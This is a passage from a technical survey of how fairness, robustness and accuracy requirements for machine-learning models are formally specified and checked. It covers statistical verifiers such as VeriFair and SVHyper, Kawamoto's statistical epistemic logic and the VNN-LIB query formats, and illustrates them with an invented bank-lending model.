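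The bank can get a narrower interval by applying Hoeffding's inequality directly to the difference between the two rates. The interval is then 0.11 to 0.29, which refutes "at most 0.10" as well. The usual bell-curve approximation gives a still narrower interval, 0.14 to 0.26, but it is only approximate, whereas Hoeffding's inequality holds for every sample size and approval rate. An undecided result may therefore be due to the method as much as to the data.

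For equal opportunity the sample is smaller because only 600 of the applicants would repay. The direct method gives a gap between 0.04 and 0.26, so even the five-point limit stays undecided.

Such a requirement is usually much easier to refute than to confirm, because developers aim for a value just under the limit. If the true gap is 0.04 and the limit is 0.05, the bank has to estimate the gap to within 0.01. This takes about 37,000 applicants per group by the direct method.

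### Confidence in a verdict

The model still either satisfies the specification or does not. The 95% describes the procedure that produced the verdict. Bastani and colleagues state the guarantee as

P(Ŷ = Y) ≥ 1 − Δ

where Y is the true answer, Ŷ is the answer that the procedure returns, and the probability is over the random samples. It is easy to misread this as the probability that a model is fair given that it passed. If every bank in a country used an unfair model, every "fair" verdict would be wrong, although a procedure with Δ = 0.05 would return such verdicts at most 5% of the time.

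The guarantee also depends on when the bank stops collecting data. Suppose it is unhappy with an undecided result, so it adds applicants and recalculates until the interval falls on one side of the limit. Each recalculation is another chance to go wrong, and the total risk can exceed 5%. Bastani and colleagues therefore use an adaptive inequality, which remains valid whenever one stops:

*e* = √((0.6 · ln(1 + ln *n* / ln 1.1) + (5/9) · ln(24/δ)) / *n*)

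With 500 applicants per group and the same risk as before, *e* rises from 0.066 to 0.113. The interval for the gap becomes −0.03 to 0.43, so the bank can no longer refute even the five-point limit. If the observed rates stayed at 60% and 40%, the bank would need about 1,140 applicants per group to refute it.

### FairSquare and VeriFair

Albarghouthi, D'Antoni and colleagues (2016), in *Fairness as a Program Property*, express group fairness in the standard form of a precondition and a postcondition. The postcondition is the limit on the ratio of the two rates. The precondition is a population model, a small program that generates random people. They imagine a government agency publishing such a model, perhaps based on census data, and companies having to prove their programs fair with respect to it.

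In their example, a program hires everyone from a top-five college and everyone whose years of experience minus their college's rank exceeds −5. In the population model, college ranks average 25 for the majority and 30 for the minority, with a standard deviation of 10. Experience averages ten years for both groups, with a standard deviation of five. The program therefore hires about 19% of the majority and 9% of the minority. The ratio of the minority rate to the majority rate is 0.48, far below 0.8, even though the program never receives the applicant's ethnicity.

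Their tool, FairSquare, calculates such probabilities as volumes. Each simulated applicant is a point in three-dimensional space, given by random numbers for ethnicity, college rank and experience. The applicants whom the program hires fill a region with flat sides. FairSquare uses a logic solver to find boxes that fit inside this region without overlapping. The probability of each box is easy to calculate, and the total over all boxes is a lower bound on the probability of being hired. Filling the rest of the space with boxes gives an upper bound. *Quantifying Program Bias* (2017) explains that, for a requirement restricted to qualified applicants, FairSquare bounds four probabilities from above and below and stops once the bounds establish whether the ratio is high enough. The boxes serve as a proof because anyone can check them afterwards.

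This answer is certain, but the method is slow. Bastani and colleagues built VeriFair, which draws people from the population model, runs the program on them and applies the adaptive inequality until it can decide. VeriFair finished each of FairSquare's own 39 benchmarks within 200 seconds, while FairSquare exceeded a 900-second limit on four. The neural networks in these benchmarks have at most two hidden neurons. VeriFair's error risk was set at one in ten billion, so its answers are practically certain.

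VeriFair only needs to run the model, so it also works for large models. Bastani and colleagues tested equal opportunity on a network that recognises sketches of dogs, using two other networks to generate sketches in the style of people from the United States and from other countries. The networks have about 16 million parameters in total. The specification required the recognition rate for foreign sketches to be at least 85% of the rate for American ones. The network failed because its ratio was about 59%. At the same error risk, VeriFair took about ten minutes and 28,000 samples.

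Verification time depends much less on the confidence required than on how close the model is to the limit. Raising the allowed risk of error to one in 100,000 only halved the time. When Bastani and colleagues instead lowered the required ratio to 60%, just above the true value, VeriFair took 84 hours, and at 59% it had not finished after 96 hours. If the true value equals the limit exactly, no amount of sampling can establish whether the model meets it.

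VeriFair has a small specification language whose formulas combine averages and constants by arithmetic, compare the results with zero, and join these comparisons with "and", "or" and "not". The language can express accuracy and both kinds of group fairness, but not rules without exceptions. The closest equivalent of the no-income rule is that the approval rate among applicants without income is at most zero. If the model obeys the rule, the rate is exactly zero, so VeriFair never stops.

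Bastani and colleagues point out that checking robustness means searching for one bad input, whereas checking group fairness is more like counting, which is generally harder to do exactly. Group fairness is easier to check by random sampling, which estimates a proportion easily but can miss a single bad input among billions.

### HyperPCTL and HyperPCTL\*

FairSquare and VeriFair handle programs that take one input and return one decision. For systems that run over time, researchers have added probabilities to the temporal logics for hyperproperties. The first such logic, HyperPCTL (2018), extends PCTL, an older logic for the probabilities of a single system's behaviour, by adding quantifiers over states.

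Wang, Nalluri and colleagues (2019), in *Statistical Model Checking for Hyperproperties*, introduced HyperPCTL\*, which names individual random executions, as HyperLTL does, and allows temporal operators inside one another. An expression such as P^π(◇*a*_π) is the probability that a random execution π eventually reaches a state where *a* holds. Formulas can add, divide and compare such probabilities. If the final state of each execution records the applicant's group and the decision, demographic parity is

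P^π(◇(A_π ∧ approve_π)) / P^π(◇A_π) − P^π′(◇(B_π′ ∧ approve_π′)) / P^π′(◇B_π′) ≤ ε

together with the same formula with A and B exchanged.

Their main example is probabilistic noninterference for a program with a secret bit and a public output bit. The output must be 0 with the same probability whether the secret is 0 or 1. If the secret is the applicant's group and the output is the lending decision, the same condition is demographic parity with a permitted gap of zero.

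The formula needs its divisions because the approval rate in group A is a proportion of that group. The formula P^π(◇A_π ⇒ ◇approve_π) instead gives the probability that an applicant is outside group A or approved. For the loan data it gives 80% for group A and 70% for group B, so the gap appears to be 10 points instead of 20. The error is worse for small groups. If group B made up 1% of applicants and the model denied all of them while approving everyone else, the gap would appear to be 1 point instead of 100. Formulas with an implication inside the probability occur in the literature on HyperPCTL\*, for instance in a requirement that a chat server's running time not reveal its secret key.

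Wang and colleagues check a formula with a sequential test, which draws executions until the evidence clearly favours one answer. The test assumes that the true probability differs from the limit by more than a set amount. This assumption guarantees that the test stops, but if it is false, the error rates no longer hold.

### Quantitative Hyper-Logic

*Statistical Verification of Quantitative Hyperproperties* (Ahmadian and Torfah, 2026) replaces "for all" and "there exists" with quantifiers that return numbers. In its Quantitative Hyper-Logic (QHL), E π is the average of a quantity over random executions, and Max π and Min π are its largest and smallest values over all possible executions. A condition after the quantifier restricts which executions count. The value of a formula is a number, which one then compares with a limit.

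Several requirements that needed separate formalisms fit into this one. Let functions such as correct(π) be 1 if the statement is true of π and 0 otherwise:

- **No-income rule:** Min π with no income. deny(π) = 1
- **Accuracy:** E π. correct(π) ≥ 0.9
- **Demographic parity:** | E π in A. approve(π) − E π′ in B. approve(π′) | ≤ 0.05
- **Average-case robustness:** E π. Max π′ close to π. loss(π′) ≤ *c*

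In the last formula, the maximum covers only inputs that can occur under the chosen distribution, so it excludes an attacker's altered pictures if they never occur there.

QHL can express HyperLTL's quantifiers as a special case. It treats a statement as 1 when true and 0 when false, then uses Min for "for all" and Max for "there exists". Unlike HyperPCTL\*, QHL cannot start a new random execution from the middle of another.

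Averages need only sampling. If all values lie between *a* and *b*, Hoeffding's inequality gives the number of samples in advance:

*N* ≥ (*b* − *a*)² · ln(2/δ) / 2*e*²

This number does not depend on the size of the system. The same is not true for estimating a maximum, because a sample may not contain the largest value or anything near it. Suppose a model's loss is 1 for one applicant in a million and 0 for all others. A thousand random applicants are enough to show that the average loss is close to zero, but the largest loss among them will almost certainly be 0 rather than 1.

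Ahmadian and Torfah therefore estimate maxima with extreme value theory, which studies how the largest values in a sample thin out. Their tool, SVHyper, picks a high threshold *u*, such as the value that 95% of the samples stay below, and fits a standard curve to the amounts by which the others exceed it. The curve has a scale σ and a shape ξ. If ξ is negative, the curve ends at

*u* − σ/ξ

which is the estimate of the maximum. With *u* = 10, σ = 2 and ξ = −0.5, for example, it is 14, even if no sample exceeded 13. If ξ is zero or positive, the curve never ends and the estimate is infinite.

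The estimate assumes that the values thin out smoothly towards the maximum, which is not true in the example of the applicant in a million. Its guarantee is also weaker than that of Hoeffding's inequality, because its error calculation is exact only in the limit as the sample grows.

The method does not work for statements that are simply true or false. For these, SVHyper searches for a counterexample and stops once it has established, at a chosen confidence level, that the probability of a counterexample is below the tolerance. With a tolerance of 5% and a confidence of 95%, 59 executions without a counterexample are enough for a formula with one quantifier. Because the resulting "for all" allows exceptions, SVHyper can give a wrong answer. In one test, it reported after 90,000 samples that a hardware controller satisfied a noninterference requirement, although a model checker had already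 shown a violation.

The main experiments combine a maximum or minimum with an average:

| Quantity | System | Tolerance | Samples | Time | Estimate | True value |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Chance that an attacker's best single guess is the password | 10⁴ passwords | 0.02 | 17 million | 142 s | 0.188 | 0.185 |
| | 10¹² passwords | 0.02 | 37 million | 322 s | 0.052 | 0.050 |
| Largest average difference in a chip's power use due to its secret key | 4-bit register | 4 mV | 0.6 million | 2 s | 7.22 mV | 7.0 mV |
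| | 16-bit register | 4 mV | 341 million | 1,364 s | 21.23 mV | 22.0 mV |
| Smallest number of people who could have sent a message | Buffer of 6 messages | 1.5 | 0.2 million | 0.6 s | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| | Buffer of 15 messages | 1.5 | 21 million | 55 s | 3.97 | 4.0 |

The number of possible passwords grew by a factor of 100 million, while the number of samples slightly more than doubled. The estimates are much closer to the true values than the tolerances require. But someone who did not know the true values could rely only on the tolerances, and an estimate of 0.052 with a tolerance of 0.02 is consistent with any true value from 0.032 to 0.072.

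Ahmadian and Torfah also tested formulas that subtract one average from another, the form demographic parity takes. At 95% confidence, SVHyper needed 8,122 samples to estimate such a difference to within 0.05, and 203,008 to within 0.01. For the bank, the 0.05 margin would require 4,061 applicants per group. Applying Hoeffding's inequality directly to the difference would require only 1,476 per group. SVHyper needs more because it divides the permitted error among the parts of a formula so that it can handle any combination of them.

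One of these tests shows how easily the limit in a specification can be confused with the error of an estimate. The specification allowed the chat server's probability of finishing in time to differ by at most 0.01 between two secret keys. For executions of 150 steps, SVHyper estimated a difference of 0.011, which Ahmadian and Torfah count as a violation. But the estimate could be off by 0.01, so the true difference may be as small as 0.001, which is within the limit. For shorter executions, the estimated differences were 0.17 and 0.25, so the server clearly leaks information.

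All of these benchmarks come from computer security, mostly from the study of information flow, and none involves a learned model. QHL can express the bank's rules, but nobody has shown that SVHyper checks them well. SVHyper discards samples that fail a quantifier's condition, which is harmless when the condition is membership of a large group. To check average-case robustness, however, it would have to keep drawing random pictures until some happened to be nearly identical. StatEL, by contrast, is a logic designed for classifiers.

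### Monitoring fairness during use

Verification before release relies on a population model, which may be wrong or go out of date. A bank can instead monitor the decisions its model makes about real applicants. A monitor for demographic parity needs only four counters, one for applicants and one for approvals in each group, whereas a monitor for the more-income rule has to store past applications.

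*Monitoring of Static Fairness* (Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues, 2025) presents monitors for systems whose inner workings are unknown but which behave like a Markov chain, where the probability of the next state depends only on the current one. The specification language can express demographic parity and equal opportunity. After each event, a monitor updates its estimate of how biased the system has been so far.

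The monitor's error bound can be uniform or pointwise. A uniform bound covers all points in time together, so with 95% confidence none of the monitor's intervals is ever wrong. A pointwise bound gives 95% confidence for each point separately, so some of the intervals in a long run will probably be wrong. A bank that wants an alarm as soon as its model breaks the rule needs a uniform bound. An auditor who looks once, on a date fixed in advance, needs only a pointwise bound.

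An estimate over the whole history reacts slowly to change. If a model treats both groups equally for 10,000 decisions and then develops a 20-point gap, the overall gap is still below two points after another 1,000 decisions. A monitor that counts only the latest 1,000 decisions would show the full gap, and with 500 applicants per group, this is enough to show that the model violates the five-point limit. But 1,000 decisions are too few to confirm that a model meets the limit, even if the observed gap is zero.

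## Statistical epistemic logic: a logic written for classifiers

HyperPCTL\* and QHL come from the study of systems that run over time. Yusuke Kawamoto, a computer scientist at Japan's National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology, started instead from the logic of knowledge. *Statistical Epistemic Logic* (Kawamoto, 2019) introduced StatEL, a logic for describing what people can learn from samples. *Towards Logical Specification of Statistical Machine Learning* (Kawamoto, 2019) applied it to classifiers, and *An Epistemic Approach to the Formal Specification of Statistical Machine Learning* (Kawamoto, 2020) extended it.

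### Possible worlds and knowledge

Someone in a windowless room with a working clock knows the time but not the weather. Epistemic logic explains this with possible worlds. The person cannot tell a rainy world from a dry one, but the clock shows the right time in both. In general, a person in world *w* knows φ, written Kφ, if φ is true in every world they cannot tell apart from *w*. An accessibility relation specifies which worlds those are.

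In most such models, a world is a single state of affairs. Kawamoto makes each world a probability distribution over states. For example, a fair coin is a world *w*₀ in which heads has probability 0.5, and a biased coin is a world *w*₁ in which heads has probability 0.4. A single flip cannot tell anyone which world they are in, but many flips can. Kawamoto measures the difference between the two worlds with a standard statistic, the χ² divergence:

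(0.4 − 0.5)²/0.5 + (0.6 − 0.5)²/0.5 = 0.04

The usual statistical test at the 5% level cannot distinguish the worlds if this number is at most 3.84/*n*, where *n* is the number of flips. After 50 flips the threshold is 0.077, so the test cannot distinguish them. After 500 flips it is 0.008, so the test can distinguish them, and someone in *w*₀ who considers only these two worlds knows that the coin is fair.

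Something outside the model picks the world, and a state within that world is then chosen at random. The worlds themselves have no probabilities, which is useful for security because nobody knows how likely an attacker is to choose one attack over another.

Anything known in this sense is true, because every world is at distance zero from itself. But someone may know something without knowing that they know it. Suppose φ is true in every world within ε of *w*, but false in a world slightly further away. Someone in *w* then knows φ, while someone in a neighbouring world may not. This happens because closeness is not transitive, which also caused the trouble with the simplest definition of global robustness. Kawamoto shows that a margin solves the problem if the distance obeys the triangle inequality, because whatever holds within 2ε of *w* is then known, with tolerance ε, in every world within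 ε of *w*.

### The grammar and its meaning

StatEL has two kinds of formulas. Static formulas ψ are about a single state, and epistemic formulas φ are about a whole world:

ψ ::= γ(*x*₁, …, *x*ₙ) | ¬ψ | ψ ∧ ψ

φ ::= ℙ_I ψ | ¬φ | φ ∧ φ | ψ ⊃ φ | K_a φ

Here γ is any basic statement about observed values, *I* is a range of probabilities, and *a* identifies an accessibility relation. For a classifier, each state records an input *x*, its correct label *y* and the predicted label *ŷ*. A world is then a test dataset, and drawing a state means picking a record at random. The three new symbols have these meanings:

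- ℙ_I ψ is true in *w* if a random record from *w* satisfies ψ with a probability in *I*.
- ψ ⊃ φ is true in *w* if φ is true in the dataset that remains after one removes every record that does not satisfy ψ.
- K_a φ is true in *w* if φ is true in every dataset that relation *a* links to *w*.

The invented loan data form a world of 1,000 records. Write approve(*x*) if the model approves applicant *x*, and repay(*x*) if the applicant would repay. Precision is the share of approved applicants who would repay, and the formula for a precision of 0.90 is

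approve(*x*) ⊃ ℙ_0.90 repay(*x*)

To evaluate the formula, we first remove the 500 rejected applicants, which doubles the weight of each remaining record from 1/1,000 to 1/500. Of the 500 approved applicants, 450 would repay, so the probability is 450/500 = 0.90 and the formula is true. Recall instead starts from the good applicants and is the share of them whom the model approves.

| Measure | Formula | Calculation |
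|---|---|---:|
| Precision | approve(*x*) ⊃ ℙ_0.90 repay(*x*) | 450/500 |
| Recall | repay(*x*) ⊃ ℙ_0.75 approve(*x*) | 450/600 |
| Accuracy | ℙ_0.80 (approve(*x*) ↔ repay(*x*)) | 800/1,000 |

A requirement would normally use a range, such as ℙ_[0.9, 1] for "at least 0.9".

StatEL has conditioning built in, through the symbol ⊃. Reading ⊃ as ordinary implication would give a precision of 0.95 instead of 0.90. HyperPCTL\* formulas need a division to get the correct value.

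If no record satisfies ψ, then ψ ⊃ φ is false whatever φ is. A model that denies everybody therefore fails every precision requirement, which seems right. The correct way to state that no record satisfies ψ is ℙ₀ ψ. Kawamoto suggests ψ ⊃ ⊥, where ⊥ is always false, but that formula is never true under the logic's own definition.

Conditions can also be nested. In Kawamoto's running example, a network detects pedestrians who are crossing the road, with a recall of 0.95 in pictures from sunny days and 0.8 in pictures from snowy days:

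(sunny(*x*) ⊃ Recall_0.95) ∧ (snowy(*x*) ⊃ Recall_0.8)

A developer can similarly require a minimum recall for each condition in a list, so that high recall in common weather cannot make up for low recall in rare weather.

### Robustness as recall in every nearby dataset

For robustness, Kawamoto links two datasets if someone could turn one into the other by changing each input by at most ε. Let h_panda(*x*) mean that people see a panda in picture *x*, and c_panda(*x*) that the classifier answers "panda". Robustness to attacks that aim for any wrong label is

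K_ε (h_panda(*x*) ⊃ ℙ_[0.9, 1] c_panda(*x*))

The formula in brackets is a recall requirement, so robustness is recall that holds in every nearby dataset.

Suppose a test set contains 100 pictures of pandas and the classifier recognises 95 of them. For 15 of the 95, an attacker can find a slightly altered picture that people still recognise but the classifier does not. One of the nearby datasets contains all 15 altered pictures, and the classifier's recall on it is 0.80. The classifier therefore has a recall of at least 0.9 on the test set, but this recall is not robust.

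A targeted attack aims for one particular wrong label, such as "gibbon". Kawamoto first considers the formula h_panda(*x*) ⊃ K_ε ℙ₀ c_gibbon(*x*), which starts from the pandas and forbids the answer "gibbon" in every nearby dataset. This tolerates no mistakes at all, and it also counts pictures that an attacker has rotated or rescaled until people no longer see a panda. Kawamoto therefore moves the condition inside the knowledge operator and allows a small share of errors:

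K_ε (h_panda(*x*) ⊃ ℙ_[0, 0.1] c_gibbon(*x*))

Moving the condition lets an attacker lower recall by making pictures that the classifier gets right unrecognisable to people, a side effect that Kawamoto does not discuss. Suppose that the classifier reliably recognises 80 of 100 pandas, and that an attacker can make 60 of those 80 unrecognisable to people. Those 60 drop out of the calculation, which leaves 40 pandas, of which the classifier recognises 20, so recall is 0.50. If all 100 can become unrecognisable, no classifier satisfies the formula, because one nearby dataset contains no pandas. The definition works as intended only if ε is too small to change what people see.

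The 2020 paper also defines robustness in words, but this definition does not quite match the formula. The verbal definition requires each altered picture to get the correct label with a probability above some limit. Most classifiers always give the same answer to the same picture, so this probability is either 0 or 1. A single mislabeled picture therefore violates the verbal definition, while the formula allows a share of pictures to be mislabeled.

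### What follows from the definitions

Kawamoto shows that robustness to untargeted attacks implies robustness to targeted ones. For example, if the classifier labels at least 90% of the pandas "panda" in every nearby dataset, it can label at most 10% of them "gibbon". Kawamoto also shows that robustness implies ordinary recall, because every dataset is near itself. Both results follow in one step from the definitions, so the new logic is hardly needed to derive them.

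Robustness is written as K_ε in front of recall, and the grammar also allows K_ε in front of precision or accuracy. Kawamoto had not found these properties in the literature on robustness. For the pedestrian detector, robust recall means that the car still detects people when there is noise in the picture, and robust precision means that noise does not make it brake suddenly when no one is there.

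The difference could matter to the bank too. Suppose no small change to an application would make the model reject a good applicant it had approved, but 250 of the 350 rejected applicants who would not repay could get approved by telling small lies. Robust recall is then 0.75, the same as ordinary recall. But in the nearby dataset where those 250 applicants lie, the model approves 750 people, of whom only 450 would repay, so robust precision is 0.60, compared with an ordinary precision of 0.90. A bank that tested only the usual kind of robustness would miss this exposure to fraud.

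### Fairness through worlds that look different

Group fairness is harder to express, because the grammar cannot subtract one probability from another. One can write that the model approves 60% of group A and 40% of group B, but not that two unspecified rates differ by at most five percentage points. Kawamoto therefore puts the comparison into the accessibility relation, which now links two worlds if the model's answers have similar distributions in both. The distance between distributions is the total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same set of labels. With only two labels, it equals the gap in approval rates, so groups A and B are 0.20 apart.

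The ordinary knowledge operator does not help here. K_ε φ means that every close world satisfies φ, whereas fairness requires that the world of group B be close. In 2019 Kawamoto solved this with a "counterfactual" operator K̄_ε, which uses the opposite relation. K̄_ε φ is true in *w* if φ is true in every world that looks *different* from *w*. Leaving out some of the notation, group fairness becomes

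A(*x*) ⊃ K̄_0.05 ¬(this world is group B)

The formula means that the answers in group B's world are not noticeably different from those in group A's world. It is false for the loan data, because the two worlds differ by 0.20. It would be true with a tolerance of 0.20.

The statement "this world is group B" has to be true only of a world that contains all members of group B in the dataset. Otherwise it would also be true of a world that contains only the members whom the model rejected, and hardly any classifier would satisfy the specification. Kawamoto needed two additional symbols to express this restriction.

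The same construction fails for individual fairness. The 2019 formula has no condition that picks out individuals. It only requires *ŷ* to be the classifier's output for *x*, which is true of every record. Read strictly, the formula therefore compares the whole dataset with itself, so every classifier satisfies it.

### Worlds as datasets: the 2020 version

In 2020, Kawamoto reported correcting errors in the fairness formulas, without listing them, and abandoned the counterfactual operators as complicated and unintuitive. Their replacement is an operator that splits a dataset into two parts and compares them directly. Group fairness is now simply

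A(*x*) ∼ B(*x*)

where the full notation also specifies the variable to compare (here *ŷ*), the distance and the tolerance. There is no longer a formula for individual fairness.

The new operator covers three families of fairness requirements. Independence is another name for demographic parity. Separation requires equal approval rates among people with the same true outcome, and includes equal opportunity as a special case. Sufficiency requires equal outcomes among people who received the same decision. The loan data give very different results for the three:

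| Requirement | Rate to compare | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Independence | Approved, among all applicants | 60.0% | 40.0% |
| Separation | Approved, among those who would repay | 81.8% | 66.7% |
| | Approved, among those who would not | 17.6% | 8.7% |
| Sufficiency | Would repay, among the approved | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| | Would repay, among the rejected | 30.0% | 30.0% |

The model satisfies sufficiency exactly and violates the other two by wide margins. The bank can infer as much from an approval or a rejection in one group as in the other, but a good applicant from group B is much less likely to get a loan than one from group A.

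The 2020 version also has an operator Δ_T, which changes the dataset by a transformation *T* before evaluating the rest of the formula. Kawamoto's example is cleaning the data. With this operator, StatEL can express all three of the bank's rules for a given dataset:

- **No-income rule:** ℙ₀ (noincome(*x*) ∧ approve(*x*))
- **More-income rule:** approve(*x*) ⊃ Δ_T ℙ₁ approve(*x*), where *T* raises every income by some amount
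- **Similar-rates rule:** A(*x*) ∼ B(*x*), with a tolerance of 0.05

The more-income formula selects the approved applicants, raises their incomes and requires the model to approve all of them again. It covers only one size of raise and only applicants in the dataset. The full rule would require the formula to hold for every size of raise and in every possible world, except those in which the model approves nobody.

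### Can anyone check these formulas?

A formula without the knowledge operator can be checked on a finite test set by counting records, in time proportional to their number. The result is exact for that test set, but the bank wants to know about the population, and the classifier formulas cannot express sampling error. This is an odd gap, since the logic was first developed to describe what can be learned from samples. For example, the loan data satisfy "precision of at least 0.90", but with 500 approved applicants, Hoeffding's inequality gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.84 to 0.96 for the true precision.

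Checking a formula that contains the knowledge operator requires examining every nearby dataset, and there may be infinitely many. Kawamoto concedes that nobody can test such formulas in practical time unless the model has few worlds, and leaves algorithms to future work.

This is too pessimistic for robust recall. An attacker can alter each picture independently, so a verifier can check the pictures one at a time. If a neural network verifier proves that 80 of 100 panda pictures keep their correct label under small changes, robust recall is at least 0.80, provided that the changes do not affect what people see. Organisers of verification competitions already count pictures this way, and the logic gives the count a precise meaning.

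A more basic difficulty is that Kawamoto's formulas take the correct label from an oracle, *H*, which might be a person looking at a picture. A StatEL specification is therefore exact only relative to that oracle's labels.

Kawamoto also excludes learning algorithms, the quality of training data, behaviour over time and requirements on whole systems. StatEL can express that a classifier treats two groups alike, but Kawamoto doubts that it suits the requirement that a model not use gender in its decisions. Belle (2023), in *Toward A Logical Theory Of Fairness and Bias*, formalises that requirement in a logic of knowledge and action. Belle's example is an automated loan agent that checks budgets, ranks applicants and makes plans, but must never come to know an applicant's protected attributes. Knowledge in this logic belongs to an agent, whereas K in StatEL's formula for robustness only means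 "in all nearby datasets". Belle's logic has no probabilities, so it cannot replace StatEL, and Belle suggests combining the two approaches.

### Was it the first?

Kawamoto describes the 2019 paper as the first work, to the author's knowledge, to use logical formulas to express statistical properties of machine learning. If read broadly, this claim is wrong, because Albarghouthi and colleagues had formalised group fairness as a property of programs three years earlier. *Quantifying Program Bias* described the resulting task as proving a probabilistic property of two sets of program traces, one for minority applicants and one for the rest. In December 2018, Bastani and colleagues published VeriFair, whose specification language covers accuracy as well as group fairness. The 2019 paper cites none of this work.

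Kawamoto seems to have been the first to use a modal logic, meaning one with operators such as "known" or "possible", for these properties. StatEL can also express robust recall, which the language of Bastani and colleagues cannot, because that language has averages but nothing that ranges over an attacker's choices. But their language came with a method for checking whether a formula is true, which is probably more useful to someone deciding whether to release a model.

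### What came after

Kawamoto planned a prototype tool in 2020, but the tools that followed instead check whether people use statistical tests correctly. Kawamoto, Sato and Suenaga (2022) point out in *Sound and Relatively Complete Belief Hoare Logic for Statistical Hypothesis Testing Programs* that StatEL cannot describe a procedure, whereas their belief Hoare logic can. It extends the classic method of using preconditions and postconditions to reason about programs. The precondition might be that the data come from a bell-shaped distribution, and the postcondition that the analyst has a statistical belief in a hypothesis.

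Kawamoto and colleagues define belief in a hypothesis based on a statistical test as knowledge that at least one of three things holds: the hypothesis is true, the sample was unrepresentative by chance, or the population does not meet the test's requirements. The logic also records the tests already performed, which exposes some common abuses. For example, suppose a company compares a new drug with two older ones, gets *p*-values of 0.03 and 0.04, and wants to claim that the drug differs from at least one of them. The logic guarantees only that the *p*-value for this combined claim is at most 0.07, which is above the usual threshold of 0.05.

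*StatWhy* (Kawamoto, Kobayashi and Suenaga, 2024) automates this reasoning for OCaml programs. No tool can prove that an unknown population follows a bell curve, so StatWhy checks that programmers have written down every requirement of the statistical tests they use. *Why3-py* (Tanaka and Kawamoto, 2026) extends the method to Python. In its main example, an analyst combines *p*-values of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 from three studies of a medicine's harms. Verification fails, and the unproved conditions help the analyst see that one of the missing requirements is the absence of publication bias, the tendency of journals to print only striking results. For standard methods of comparing two to seven groups, verification takes 10 to 94 seconds. A bank could use such a tool to check how its analysts test for a gap in approval rates, but the tool would not examine the lending model itself.

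Another later logic, in *Formalizing Statistical Causality via Modal Logic* (2022), has operators for interventions, so that its formulas can distinguish causes from correlations.

Other researchers appear to have used StatEL mainly as a point of comparison for their own logics. *A Logic of "Black Box" Classifier Systems* (2022) describes classifiers with yes-or-no features, using one operator that ranges over inputs and another that ranges over classifiers, but no statistics. Pichler and Tagliaferri (2026), in *Robust Classification in ML*, name Kawamoto's work as one of the two approaches most similar to theirs, but the worlds in their logic are single inputs instead of datasets. They also prove that their inference rules are complete, meaning that the rules can derive everything that follows logically from a set of formulas.

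In Pichler and Tagliaferri's logic, a label is robust at an input if it stays the same throughout some neighbourhood of that input. With ordinary distances this is too easy to satisfy, because the neighbourhood can be arbitrarily small. They therefore let a person mark the clear examples of each class, and count as neighbourhoods only the sets that these marks generate. In their example, a person marks three out of five handwritten eights as clear. All three have two distinct circles and the other two do not, so "robustly an eight" implies "has two circles" although "an eight" does not. They leave degrees of robustness and probabilities to future work, so the logic cannot yet express how robust a label is or how often it is right.

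## Specification languages that testing and verification tools accept

The bank's more-income rule can be written in one line of logic, but a tool can check it only if it is written in a language the tool accepts. Not every language can express the rule, and the tools differ in how much their results prove. In the examples, an application consists of three numbers (income, debt and years in the current job), each scaled to between 0 and 1, and the model approves any application whose score is at least zero.

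### VNN-LIB 1.0 and its four faults

Many neural network verifiers read VNN-LIB, the specification format of the annual verification competition. The network is in a separate ONNX (Open Neural Network Exchange) file. Ladner and colleagues report that the 2026 competition again used both formats.

A VNN-LIB 1.0 file is a list of conditions on the numbers X0, X1, … that enter the network and the numbers Y0, Y1, … that leave it. The no-income rule takes four lines:

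```
(assert (and (<= 0.0 X0) (<= X0 0.0)))   ; no income
(assert (and (<= 0.0 X1) (<= X1 1.0)))   ; any debt
(assert (and (<= 0.0 X2) (<= X2 1.0)))   ; any time in the job
(assert (>= Y0 0.0))                     ; approved
```

The text after each semicolon is a comment. The four conditions describe a violation, so the bank hopes the verifier finds no numbers that satisfy them all. A picture needs such a line for every pixel, and *The CAISAR Platform* notes that these files are cumbersome to write and even harder to read.

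The more-income rule does not fit into this format, because it needs two applications of the model and the specification file has only one set of inputs. The usual workaround is to merge two copies of the model into a product network. Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026) object in *VNN-LIB 2.0* that a verifier then cannot reuse its results about one copy for the other. The verifier also examines a different model file from the one the bank will deploy.

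They list this restriction as one of four faults of version 1.0:

- It has no official grammar, so developers of verifiers have implemented variants that are incompatible with one another.
- It assumes a single network with a single input and a single output.
- It has no number types. Deployed networks round their results to a fixed number of digits, but many verifiers calculate as if numbers were exact, and a user cannot specify which of the two the verifier should assume.
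- It has no semantics, meaning no exact rule for which mathematical question a file poses. Without one, nobody can prove that a verifier answers the question correctly.

The missing number types can affect verification results. *The CAISAR Platform* describes a case in which the verifier Marabou proved property 10 of the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks, but Marabou's own Python interface reported a counterexample to it. A likely reason is that the specification used numbers with twice as many bits as the networks did.

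### Version 2.0

The VNN-LIB developers released version 2.0 in December 2025. A query now begins by declaring its networks, so the more-income rule can be written directly (the line with the version number is left out here):

```
(declare-network f
  (declare-input  X float32 [3])
  (declare-output Y float32 [1]))
(declare-network g
  (equal-to f)
  (declare-input  V float32 [3])
  (declare-output W float32 [1]))

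(assert (> V[0] X[0]))     ; the second applicant earns more
(assert (== V[1] X[1]))    ; same debt
(assert (== V[2] X[2]))    ; same time in the job
(assert (>= Y[0] 0.0))     ; the first applicant is approved
(assert (< W[0] 0.0))      ; the second is denied
```

A real query would also limit each number to its permitted range. The line "equal-to f" means that both names refer to the same model file, so the verifier can share calculations between the copies. The declaration "isomorphic-to" is for two networks with the same structure but different weights. The bank could use it to check whether retraining has turned anyone's approval into a denial. A query can also set conditions on values inside a network, such as the output of a hidden layer.

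The type "float32" means a 32-bit number with rounding. Roy and colleagues did not want to exclude the many verifiers that ignore rounding, so they added a type called "real". Anyone who uses "real" in a specification explicitly permits the verifier to assume exact arithmetic, and accepts that the answer may be wrong for the deployed network.

Defining what a query means was harder, because it depends on what the ONNX file means, and ONNX has no formal semantics. A working group formed in 2024 to write a semantics for part of the format, but by 2026 it had announced no release date. Roy and colleagues therefore define a "network theory", which lists what VNN-LIB needs from a model format. The list includes the available number types, a rule for which models fit a declaration, the function that each model computes, and the meaning of operations such as + and ≤. They define VNN-LIB relative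 to any theory that supplies these items, so a new version of ONNX will need a new theory but no change to the query language.

The bank's query will have an exact meaning once somebody defines exactly which function an ONNX file computes, but that definition is still missing.

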